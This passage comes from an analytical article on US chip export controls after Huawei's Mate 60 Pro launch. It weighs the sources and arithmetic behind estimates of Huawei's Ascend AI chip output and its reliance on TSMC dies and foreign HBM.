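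But most of the package was already being prepared. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* explains that the new limits on machines were meant to match Dutch and Japanese rules under an arrangement the three countries reached in January 2023. The Standard's *US warned China of revised chip rules* reports that American officials told Beijing in advance to keep relations stable. The two main rules ran to 295 and 141 pages and answered public comments on the 2022 controls, which would have been hard to do from scratch in the seven weeks after the phone's release.

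The stated reasons also had little to do with phones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not mention Huawei's phone in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The main change to the chip rules restricted the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits. BIS exempted many consumer chips, including those in phones. It added 13 companies to the Entity List, including the AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. Officials told reporters on a call that the purpose was to close loopholes and keep up with technical developments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*.

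The phone may have influenced one detail of the US controls. US export rules normally exempt foreign-made goods with only a small share of American content. BIS removed that exemption for certain lithography machines unless the exporting country had an equivalent control, and CSIS noted that the American rules now went further than the Dutch ones on some DUV machines. These machines mattered directly to SMIC's 7nm production. But SemiAnalysis had criticised the gap in January 2023, well before the phone's launch, and no official has said that the launch prompted the change.

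### Supplies to SMIC's most advanced plant

The phone's clearest effect came in late 2023, when the Commerce Department sent dozens of letters suspending American suppliers' permission to sell to SMIC South, a plant in Shanghai. Experts believed the plant had made the phone's chip. The letters became public the following February, when *US targets China's top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro* (Alper and Freifeld, 2024) reported them. Three people familiar with the matter told Alper and Freifeld that Washington had acted after the plant produced the chip.

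The October 2022 rules had effectively banned supplies to such plants, but they let companies continue under existing licences, which generally last four years. Entegris, a Massachusetts company that makes filters, gases and chemicals for chip factories, had kept shipping to SMIC South under one of these licences until the letters arrived. Reuters found no sign that Entegris had broken any rule.

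The link between the phone and the letters rests on unnamed sources, and Commerce declined to comment. It is still more convincing than the link between the phone and the October rules, because the letters were aimed specifically at the factory that made the chip and arrived within about four months of the launch. Without the phone, Washington might well have let the licences run out.

McCaul called the department's delay "negligent". The letters stopped millions of dollars' worth of Entegris's shipments, but the damage to SMIC was probably limited. Lita Shon-Roy, head of the research firm Techcet, said a sudden loss of American supplies could interrupt production for three to nine months, depending on how much the plant had in stock. The plant could then find most of what it needed in China, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Huawei's phone business shows no sign of a long interruption. It launched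 another flagship in April 2024 and led the Chinese market in 2025.

### Intel and Qualcomm

On 7 May 2024 Commerce confirmed that it had revoked some licences to export to Huawei. They included licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei, according to Reuters' *US revokes Intel, Qualcomm's export licenses to sell to China's Huawei*.

The more immediate cause of the revocations was a different Huawei product, the MateBook X Pro, a laptop launched in April with Intel's new Core Ultra 9 processor. On 24 April, Republican lawmakers wrote to Raimondo that the news suggested her department had authorised the sale, in a letter released by Senator Marco Rubio's office (2024). Commerce confirmed the revocations 13 days later. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the department's spokesperson referred only to a "constantly changing threat environment and technological landscape".

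The phone was part of the background. The House chairs had demanded an end to all Huawei licences the previous September, and Fortune (2024) reported that the administration was under pressure after signs of progress in China's chip industry. But the phone caused alarm because it suggested that Huawei could do without American processors, and the laptop because it showed that Huawei was still buying them. A year later Huawei launched the MateBook Fold with its own Kirin X90.

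### The December 2024 rules

In December 2024 the administration restricted exports to another 140 companies, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. announces new export controls against China's chip industry*. The same round tightened controls on chipmaking tools and brought in the countrywide restriction on high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

No official statement ties these measures to the phone, and by then there were more immediate explanations. Raimondo had promised in October 2023 to update the rules "at least annually". Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that Washington was negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments over new limits on chipmaking for that autumn. Sullivan was concerned about the record stock of equipment that China had built up. He argued that stockpiles lose value as machines need servicing and parts, so it was "absolutely not too late" to tighten the rules.

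In November 2024 McCaul's House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote to Estevez about SMIC again, with newer complaints. Its *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) cites reports from that autumn about a TSMC chip in a Huawei product and about Chinese companies' hidden factories.

The HBM restriction has even less to do with a phone, because HBM goes into AI processors. On 27 August 2023, the day Raimondo's trip began, the chairman of the Chinese AI company iFlytek said that Huawei's AI chips had caught up with Nvidia's A100. CSIS considered this disclosure more important than the phone. It fits the later rules better, but there is no evidence that either the statement or the phone caused them.

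### Did the disclosure backfire on China?

People who expected the phone to backfire could cite ChinaTalk's claim that reports of SMIC's first 7nm chip in 2022 had helped bring about that October's controls and the CHIPS Act. Analysts had warned at the time that the discovery could lead to further sanctions, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top chip maker SMIC may have achieved tech breakthrough, experts say*.

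The argument is weak for the CHIPS Act, because Congress had been debating chip subsidies since 2020 when it passed the act in late July 2022, days after the TechInsights report. It is more plausible for the export controls. In 2022 Commerce sent letters to the toolmakers Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA restricting shipments to advanced Chinese factories, and later turned the restrictions into general rules, as The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments* reports. A working 7nm chip from SMIC was an obvious reason to restrict these shipments. But the letters that year also covered AI chips from Nvidia and AMD, which had nothing to do with SMIC's process, so the discovery can explain only part of the policy.

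Fewer new controls remained for the 2023 phone to trigger, because the countrywide controls already existed, the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to join them, and BIS was preparing an update. The administration did not go as far as the ban on servicing foreign machines that ChinaTalk had warned of, and it did not put blocking sanctions on Huawei or SMIC in 2023 or 2024.

The disclosure therefore backfired slightly. SMIC's best plant probably lost its remaining American supplies sooner because of it, and Republicans used it as an example for more than a year. If Huawei or Beijing had hoped to persuade Washington that the controls were futile, they failed under Biden, whose administration tightened the controls at every revision. If Huawei mainly wanted to sell phones, it gave up very little to sell 7 million in a single quarter.

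## How many Ascend chips was Huawei said to make, and who said so?

Outsiders could roughly check SMIC's output against phone sales, but Huawei's Ascend AI processors are harder to count because they go to data centres and Huawei rarely discloses its output or yield. Almost every figure in the American debate came from an unnamed person, an outside analyst or a US official. The totals for 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips to about 800,000. IDC later counted about 812,000 shipped that year, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026).

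The Ascend 910B, Huawei's main AI chip in 2024, has one processor die. The 910C has two of the same dies in one package. The Ascend 950 family followed in 2026. Its 950PR and 950DT versions differ mainly in their memory.

### Figures from unnamed people

In November 2024 Reuters reported a yield of about 20% for the 910C and 50% for the 910B. TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024) relays the report and compares these yields with the 70% that commercial production generally needs. Huawei had cut its production targets and was delivering late. By July, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had received fewer than 30,000 of the more than 100,000 910Bs it had ordered that year.

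Three months later, the Financial Times was much more positive. Its industry sources said the yield on Huawei's latest AI chips had doubled in a year to nearly 40%, making the Ascend line profitable for the first time. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs in 2025, after 200,000 910Bs in 2024.

Bloomberg's sources, quoted in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, said in September 2025 that Huawei would make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, and 100,000 of a successor. They also said Huawei had told customers it could sell them 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, and was keeping about 100,000 for its own cloud business and possibly for state-linked projects. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gave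 a target of roughly 750,000 950PRs for the year, without identifying its source.

Only the newsrooms know who these people were, so others can only guess at their motives. Someone at Huawei or SMIC could gain from news of profits and rising output, which attracts customers and investors. SMIC's shares rose more than 4% in Hong Kong around the time of Bloomberg's report. A competitor could gain from news of bad yields, and so could an insider who wanted Washington to believe that the existing controls were enough. Bloomberg's sources don't seem to have been simply promoting Chinese chipmaking, because they also called the yields underwhelming and a reported plan to triple Chinese chip production unrealistic.

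Other writers soon repeated the leaked numbers as facts. In *Despite Huawei's progress, Nvidia continues to dominate AI chips market in China*, the Berlin think tank MERICS stated flatly that Huawei sold 200,000 910Bs in 2024 and planned 300,000 for 2025, then drew conclusions about the weakness of China's chip industry.

### Analysts and an American official

Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, gave a higher estimate. In May 2025 he forecast that Huawei would ship about 700,000 Ascend chips that year, with a yield of around 30%, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Wccftech quotes his note as saying "potentially at 700k+ units", so he allowed for a higher number. The Wall Street Journal had estimated 800,000 that spring, according to xpu.pub's *Huawei's Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China's AI Void*.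 Rakesh had no obvious reason to lean either way, because investors pay for a broker's research whether it is good or bad news for Huawei.

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article that argues for tighter export controls, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put Ascend shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. They called the 200,000 figure then in circulation "significantly off the mark". Both parts of their forecast suited the argument for tighter controls. They attributed the high 2025 output largely to foreign parts that Huawei had obtained despite the controls, and they expected output to fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if Washington kept foreign memory out. But SemiAnalysis also sells its numbers to subscribers, who would notice if they were badly wrong.

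The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025. This adds little support to the SemiAnalysis figure, because Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates to get its Huawei numbers. For 2026, it modelled production of 1.5 million chips and noted that the Wall Street Journal had reported that Huawei expected to make that many. Half of Epoch AI's total is the target of 750,000 950PRs that Tom's Hardware had reported, so the total can't be used to check that target.

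The lowest estimate came from the US government. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS under President Trump, told a House subcommittee that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). He was there to request $303 million, the largest budget in the bureau's history, and gave the figure when the chair asked about reports of Chinese output, according to a summary by the newsletter Nimitz Tech (2025). The low figure helped him show that the controls worked, but to justify more money he also had to show that a threat remained, and in the same answer he warned against "a false sense of security".

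Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it argues that the controls hand its Chinese customers to Huawei. In 2026 it published a report highlighting Huawei's large stockpile of chips. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, told The Wire China that the stockpile instead showed how well the controls were holding Huawei back.

### What Huawei said

Writing that "Huawei claimed" one of these totals is usually wrong. Huawei did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about the 2026 plan. It also did not immediately respond to questions from Fortune (2025) about a Wall Street Journal report, also based on unnamed sources, on a new Ascend chip. The closest thing to a company figure for 2025 is the 200,000 910Cs Huawei reportedly offered customers, which is known only through Bloomberg's sources.

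Huawei has said more publicly since then, but not how many chips it makes. At its annual conference in September 2026, rotating chairman David Wang said the company had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", its name for systems that link many AI chips, to more than 370 customers. The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* notes that he did not say how many chips a supernode holds. If each had 384, like Huawei's 2025 CloudMatrix 384, the total would be more than 384,000 chips, but Huawei's systems come in several sizes.

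Eric Xu, another rotating chairman, told reporters at the conference that Huawei could not make enough chips even for China. He also thought that Ascend's share of the Chinese market should be higher than Nvidia's. Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre* reports that Huawei gave no data to support this. Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* reports that IDC put Nvidia's share at 34% and Huawei's at 28% for the first half of 2026. Xu may have been thinking of more recent months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was further from IDC's figures when he said in the spring that his company's share had "dropped to zero".

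| Date | Source | Where the figure came from | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Reuters, relayed by TrendForce | Unnamed people | Yield | 910C about 20%, 910B about 50% |
| Feb 2025 | Financial Times, relayed by TrendForce | Unnamed industry sources | Yield | Nearly 40% |
| Feb 2025 | Financial Times, relayed by TrendForce | Unnamed industry sources | Planned production in 2025 | 100,000 910C and 300,000 910B |
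| Spring 2025 | Wall Street Journal, relayed by xpu.pub | Newspaper's estimate | Shipments in 2025 | 800,000 |
| May 2025 | Mizuho, relayed by TechNode | Broker's analyst | Shipments in 2025; yield | About 700,000; about 30% |
| June 2025 | Kessler, reported by Bloomberg Law | US government | Capacity in 2025 | 200,000 |
| Sept 2025 | Patel and colleagues | Research firm | Shipments | 507,000 in 2024, 805,000 in 2025 |
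| Sept 2025 | Bloomberg, carried by Gulf News | Unnamed people | Planned production in 2026 | About 600,000 910C |
| Sept 2025 | Bloomberg, carried by Gulf News | Unnamed people | Dies, all Ascend models | Up to 1 million in 2025, up to 1.6 million in 2026 |
| May 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Not identified | Production target for 2026 | About 750,000 950PR |
| 2026 | Wall Street Journal, cited by Epoch AI | Huawei's reported expectation | Shipments in 2026 | 1.5 million |

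### Dies, packages and cards

"Chip" can mean either a single die or the finished package. A card is the circuit board that carries the package, and Reuters uses "cards" and "chips" interchangeably for IDC's count. Shipments can exceed capacity when a company uses old stock, and Bloomberg's projections included dies already in Huawei's inventory.

Bloomberg's figures for 2026 are easy to misread because they include both dies and finished chips. The planned 600,000 910Cs need 1.2 million dies, and 100,000 of the successor, which has four dies each, need another 400,000. Together they account for the 1.6 million dies in the report, but only 700,000 finished chips, so mistaking dies for chips would more than double the planned output. The Wall Street Journal's similar figure of 1.5 million counts finished units, and so describes more than twice as much output as Bloomberg's.

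People in the industry also confuse dies with packages when counting Nvidia's chips. Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell processors, but Epoch AI points out that he was counting dies. Each package holds two dies, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million packages.

SemiAnalysis's estimate is about 15% higher than Bloomberg's in chips but almost 50% higher in dies, assuming its chips other than 910Cs were all one-die 910Bs. Bloomberg's sources put 2025 production at up to 1 million dies. The 300,000 910Cs they described would use 600,000 of those, leaving at most 400,000 for 910Bs and a total of about 700,000 chips. SemiAnalysis's 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 other chips would need about 1.46 million dies.

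These counts don't measure computing power. Epoch AI calculates that the 1.5 million chips it expects from Huawei in 2026 would together have about as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022.

### What does a 40% yield mean?

The yield figures are harder to compare than the totals because news reports seldom explain how the yield was calculated. Suppose SMIC's yield of Ascend dies is 50% and packaging ruins one chip in five, the loss Epoch AI assumes. If the factory tests the dies first and packages only good ones, 40% of the dies it started with end up in working 910Cs (0.5 × 0.8). If it packaged untested dies in pairs, both would have to work, and only 20% of the finished 910Cs would work (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8).

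All the figures that Reuters and the Financial Times published could therefore have come from the same production line. That's unlikely, because manufacturers normally test dies before packaging them. But the reported rise from 20% to 40% doesn't prove that SMIC had become twice as good at making the dies.

Some independent evidence supports a yield near 40%. In 2023, SemiAnalysis's Chinese sources put SMIC's defects at about 0.14 per square centimetre. Each of the 910C's dies measures about 6.65 square centimetres, according to Epoch AI. With those numbers, the formula that gave 86% for the Mate 60 Pro's small processor (*e* to the power −*AD*) gives 39% for an Ascend die. A 20% yield would require about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At that density, 72% of dies the size of the Kirin 9020 phone chip would still be free of defects.

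Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the 950's two dies smaller, at about 4 square centimetres each, to improve the yield. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the formula gives a yield of 57% for a die that size. But SMIC makes the 950PR on its newer and more difficult N+3 process, so the real yield may be lower.

### How 2025 turned out

IDC's count is the best available check on the totals, although IDC is also an outside firm making estimates. The count covers shipments within China, and Reuters' account doesn't break it down by Ascend model.

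| Estimate for 2025 | Finished chips | Share of IDC's 812,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 200,000 | 25% |
| Financial Times | 400,000 | 49% |
| Bloomberg, converted from dies | up to about 700,000 | 86% |
| Mizuho | about 700,000 | 86% |
| Wall Street Journal | 800,000 | 99% |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 99% |

None of the totals in the table, including those from leaks and analysts, overstated Huawei's output in 2025. The US government's estimate was about a quarter of IDC's count, and the plan leaked to the Financial Times was about half. The one clear exaggeration was a loose remark by Patel and colleagues, who wrote that they expected Huawei "to be able to make millions of chips this year" in the same article that forecast 805,000.

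SemiAnalysis published its estimate in September, when two-thirds of the year was over, so it had an easier task than the Financial Times did in February. The Wall Street Journal's figure is more impressive because it was nearly as accurate and came out in the spring, before Kessler testified.

Kessler's number is hard to defend as a limit on production. A wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so even the lowest published yield, 20%, gives 16 good dies, enough for 8 chips. Making 200,000 910Cs would take about 2,100 wafers a month before packaging losses, roughly a tenth of the 20,000 a month implied for SMIC's 7nm and 5nm lines. SMIC could have passed 200,000 by making fewer phone chips, unless a shortage of memory or something else limited production.

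The 200,000 figure he gave Congress was far too low as an estimate of how many Ascend chips Huawei could make. It could have been a reasonable estimate of something narrower, since it matches the number of 910Cs that Huawei reportedly offered to outside customers. He may also have been leaving out chips built on dies from TSMC, which SemiAnalysis included.

The Financial Times may have had an accurate plan that Huawei then exceeded, but the newspaper's other figures suggest that its sources generally gave low numbers. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, repeat from the same report that Huawei made over 75% of China's AI chips, but in IDC's data for 2025 Huawei had only 49% of Chinese vendors' shipments. The sources could have made that error if they knew Huawei's output well but underestimated its competitors, or if they didn't know either very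 well.

The Financial Times put Huawei's 2024 total at 200,000 chips and SemiAnalysis put it at 507,000, and the figure is still disputed. According to IDC, Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025. Its half-yearly rate would have had to triple at once if it had shipped only 200,000 in 2024, but rise by only about 20% if it had shipped 507,000. The higher figure seems more plausible, although late deliveries to ByteDance show that Huawei had serious trouble meeting orders in 2024.

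### How 2026 is turning out

IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to Baptista and Pan, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Most of that growth had already happened by the end of 2025. If Huawei shipped 812,000 chips in 2025 and a little over 300,000 of them by June, it shipped about 500,000 in the second half. The figure for the first half of 2026 was only about 14% higher.

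Two predictions for 2026 already look too low. By the end of June, Huawei had shipped nearly twice the roughly 300,000 chips that SemiAnalysis forecast for the year. SemiAnalysis assumed that Huawei would have to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory once its foreign stocks ran out, and did not account for the 950PR, which probably uses a more ordinary type of memory. Huawei had also shipped 82% of the 700,000 chips in the plan that Bloomberg reported.

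The Wall Street Journal's figure of 1.5 million chips is still possible. Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. In 2025 it shipped up to 70% more in the second half than in the first.

Other evidence suggests a somewhat lower total. IDC expects the whole Chinese market to grow 19% in 2026, which would mean about 2.75 million chips from all suppliers in the second half. If Huawei keeps its 28% share, it would ship about 770,000 of those and finish the year with roughly 1.34 million. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. At the 2025 average of about $9,200 a chip, that would also be 1.3 million chips, or fewer if the average price has risen.

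Weak demand is unlikely to be the reason if Huawei falls short. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the chip had sold out there by late August. The Straits Times reported in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that the AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre, and that Huawei has raised that chip's price by 60%, telling customers that components are scarce. Huawei also has little time to increase output this year. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. At that pace, a chip finished in December started as a wafer in April, so any production lines added over the summer will mostly affect 2027 output.

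The target of 750,000 950PRs is the hardest to judge, because no published count is broken down by model. Tom's Hardware expected full-scale shipments of the 950PR only in the second half of the year. If that was right, most of the 572,000 chips Huawei shipped by June were older models, probably exceeding the 430,000 older chips that Epoch AI allowed for the whole year. Otherwise, Huawei began volume production of the 950PR sooner than Tom's Hardware expected.

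## How much of Ascend output depended on foreign parts?

IDC's count of about 812,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025 covers finished chips, regardless of where their parts were made. Many of the Ascend chips sold in China that year, and possibly nearly all, contained processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix in South Korea. The count is therefore a poor measure of what Chinese factories could make.

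### The dies ordered by Sophgo

On 22 October 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei AI accelerator and found a 910B processor made by TSMC. TSMC noted in Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* that it had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. A source quoted by The Japan Times (2024) said that TechInsights told TSMC about the chip before publishing, and that TSMC then alerted the US Commerce Department.

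TSMC matched the die to a design it was making for Sophgo, a Chinese company, and suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. will blacklist company whose TSMC chip was discovered*. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. Washington ordered TSMC in November to stop sending China advanced chips of this kind and blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, as Verdict notes. Huawei said TSMC had made no chips for it since the 2020 rules, which is hard to reconcile with the teardown unless Huawei meant only that it had placed no orders itself.

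Outside estimates of the number of dies agree closely. According to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*, Lennart Heim, then at the research institute RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies matching Sophgo's design, and thought they had probably ended up with Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million. They call this stock a die bank, meaning finished dies kept for later use.

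The reported cost is consistent with 2.9 million working dies. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, April 2025) reported that Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7nm wafers through Sophgo. At $10,000 a wafer, the price CSIS assumed for SMIC, that would buy 50,000 wafers, enough for about 4 million dies. If 2.9 million worked, the yield was about 73%, which is believable for a process TSMC had run for years. The $500 million may not be independent evidence, though. Reuters had reported a week earlier that TSMC might have to pay a fine of $1 billion or more, and US rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so the figure could have been calculated by halving the possible fine. Notebookcheck later wrote that TSMC had been fined $1 billion, but Reuters had described only a possible penalty.

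### Inside the 910C

The 910B teardown left open the possibility that Huawei had moved production to SMIC for its next chip. TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August 2025 that it had obtained a 910C and released its first analyses to subscribers. On 3 October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had examined multiple samples and concluded that TSMC made the processor dies. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came from Samsung and SK Hynix and was an older type, HBM2E, according to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’*.

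TSMC replied that this was the same die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024 and that it had since halted production. The reply is consistent with Huawei using up a stockpile, and it means the finding did not reveal a new leak.

The samples can't show what share of all 910Cs contained TSMC dies. Suppose TechInsights had picked five chips at random. If SMIC had made the dies for half of all 910Cs, the chance of finding TSMC dies in all five would be only 3% (0.5 to the fifth power). If SMIC had made a fifth of them, the chance would be 33%, so the result would be unremarkable. TechInsights also had its samples by August, and chips that Huawei built later in the year could have been different.

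Other samples support the same conclusion. Patel and colleagues wrote in April that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others had TSMC dies. They called it a common misconception that the 910C was made in China. They said SMIC could make the chip, but thought TSMC had made the vast majority.

TSMC may also have made other parts of Huawei's AI systems. In their September article, Patel and colleagues said they believed Huawei had used shell companies to get TSMC to make its data-centre processor and the networking switches in its 384-chip CloudMatrix system. They gave less evidence for this than for the Ascend dies. If they are right, this left SMIC with more capacity for Ascend.

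### Why shipments say little about SMIC

The 2.9 million dies were enough for every Ascend chip that Huawei is thought to have shipped in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis's figures imply about 1.46 million dies for 2025. For 2024, SemiAnalysis gives 507,000 chips, most of them 910Bs with one die each, which implies between 507,000 and 760,000 dies. The two-year total is between 2.0 and 2.2 million. If packaging ruined one chip in five, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have used between 2.5 and 2.8 million.

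The same shipments are just as easy to explain without TSMC. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives the area of the 910B die as 665 square millimetres, more than six times that of the Mate 60 Pro's processor. A 300mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 106 dies if none of it were wasted. Because rectangular dies leave gaps at the edge of a round wafer, a standard correction subtracts π*d*/√(2*A*), where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* the die's area. That takes off 26 and leaves about 80 dies per wafer.

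At a yield of 40%, 32 of the 80 dies work, which is enough for sixteen 910Cs, twice as many as at 20%. The table shows how many wafers SMIC would have needed each month in 2025, with Mizuho's 30% estimate as a middle case.

| Yield | 910Cs per wafer | Wafers a month for 200,000 910Cs | Wafers a month for SemiAnalysis's 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 2,100 | 7,600 |
| 30% | 12 | 1,400 | 5,100 |
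| 40% | 16 | 1,000 | 3,800 |

These figures leave out packaging losses. If one chip in five is lost that way, each wafer count rises by a quarter, and the highest becomes about 9,500. That is about half the lowest published estimate of Chinese capacity at 7nm and below, which is about 20,000 wafers a month. SMIC could therefore have made every Ascend die in 2025 if it had diverted enough wafers from phone chips, but it could also have made none. The shipment total would be the same in both cases, so the teardowns are much better evidence of who made the dies.

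SemiAnalysis's case for SMIC contains a mistake, by the same arithmetic. Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month", but that many wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies, working or not. At yields of 20% to 40%, 320,000 to 640,000 would work each month, or about 4 to 8 million a year, so the claim makes sense if "month" should read "year". They also write that all of SMIC's advanced capacity, which they put at 45,000 wafers a month, could make tens of millions of dies a year. That is about right at a 40% yield, which gives 17 million.

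Some of the article's other figures are also hard to reconcile. In one passage, SMIC would make 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025 if there were enough memory for them. In another, Huawei's total with enough memory is 1.175 million. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, seems to have read the first passage's total of almost 1.5 million as dies, since his *China’s AI Chip Deficit* cites SemiAnalysis for "as many as 1.5 million AI chip dies". Read as chips, the same total implies about 2.5 million dies from SMIC, so any estimate of SMIC's output that relies on this article calls for caution.

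### The scarcest part sets the limit

Each 910C needs two dies and eight stacks of HBM. A company with *D* working dies and *H* stacks can build *D*/2 or *H*/8 chips, whichever is smaller, and will then lose some in packaging.

Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks directly. About 7 million arrived in December 2024, between the announcement of the US restrictions on the 2nd and the deadline for full compliance on the 31st. The 2.9 million TSMC dies were enough for only 1.45 million 910Cs, so the foreign dies would have run out slightly before the foreign memory. Additional dies from SMIC made memory scarcer relative to dies.

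Without foreign memory, Huawei could make far fewer Ascend chips. The article forecasts that CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs. At a 20% yield, SMIC could make the dies for them with about 2,600 wafers a month, so memory would be the tighter limit even on the lowest estimate of SMIC's capacity. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory. Five million would need ten million working dies, or about 26,000 wafers a month at a 40% yield. SMIC could manage that with the 60,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expected for 2026, but not with 20,000.

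SemiAnalysis expected China's foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, but its shipment figures suggest the supply could have lasted longer. The calculation below assumes that a 910B uses four stacks, half as many as a 910C, because the 910C joins two 910Bs.

| | TSMC dies | Foreign HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | 2.9 million | 13 million |
| In chips shipped in 2024 and 2025 | 2.0 to 2.2 million | 7.9 to 8.9 million |
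| The same, if packaging ruined one chip in five | 2.5 to 2.8 million | 9.8 to 11.1 million |
| Left over in that case | 0.1 to 0.4 million | 1.9 to 3.2 million |

The row for leftover dies assumes that SMIC made none, so any dies it did make would have left more of TSMC's in storage. The leftover memory could have gone into another 240,000 to 400,000 910Cs, but Huawei may not have owned all of it. SemiAnalysis described the 13 million stacks as Huawei's in its April article but as China's in its September one, and other Chinese companies also make AI chips.

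### Did the official estimate count only Chinese-made chips?

The die bank could explain the gap between Jeffrey Kessler's estimate of 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025 and shipments four times as large. Kessler may have meant only chips with dies made in China, while SemiAnalysis's total also includes chips with TSMC dies. According to TrendForce, the Wall Street Journal's figure of over 800,000 was for deliveries to customers such as state telecom companies and ByteDance. Huawei could fill those orders from any stock it had.

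If SMIC made the dies for 200,000 910Cs, it supplied 400,000 of the 1.46 million dies in SemiAnalysis's total for 2025. Huawei would then have needed about 1.06 million from the die bank, or 1.3 million with packaging losses. The bank should still have held at least 1.9 million after 2024, enough to cover this.

But this is an inference, and no available source confirms that Kessler counted this way. McGuire comes closest, though he does not say that his argument explains Kessler's number. He writes that the TSMC dies make it uncertain how many of the dies in 2025's chips came from SMIC, and that TSMC may have made the vast majority of 910Bs and 910Cs, or even all of them. His evidence is that the Ascend 950 had less processing power than the 910C on Huawei's roadmap, which would be odd if Huawei could already make the 910C in China.

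McGuire also wrongly presents SemiAnalysis as agreeing with Kessler. He cites it as predicting that the memory shortage would limit output to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but the September article applies that limit to 2026 and forecasts 805,000 for 2025.

Even if Kessler counted only Chinese-made chips, he gave Congress a misleading picture of how many AI chips Chinese companies were about to receive. His department had known about the TSMC dies for eight months, so it could have given both numbers. If SMIC was making as many dies as SemiAnalysis thought, his figure was also much too low for a count of domestic chips. The teardowns are a reason to doubt that SMIC was making that many in the first half of 2025, but they provide little evidence about the second half.

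Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on China, went further in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that December (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He cited the teardown as evidence that the 910C "was not made in China" and doubted that China could make the chip at scale, "or even at all". The teardown supports the first claim for the chips TechInsights opened, but it doesn't show what SMIC could produce once Huawei's stock ran low.

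### SMIC's part in 2026

Shipments in 2026 are better evidence of Chinese manufacturing than those in 2025, because the die bank was too small to account for them. If the 572,000 chips that IDC counted in the first half of 2026 were almost all two-die 910Cs and 950s, they contained about 1.14 million dies. The total since the start of 2024 would then be 3.1 to 3.4 million dies, or 3.9 to 4.2 million with packaging losses. TSMC's 2.9 million dies could not have covered that total, so SMIC had probably supplied between 200,000 and 1.3 million by June.

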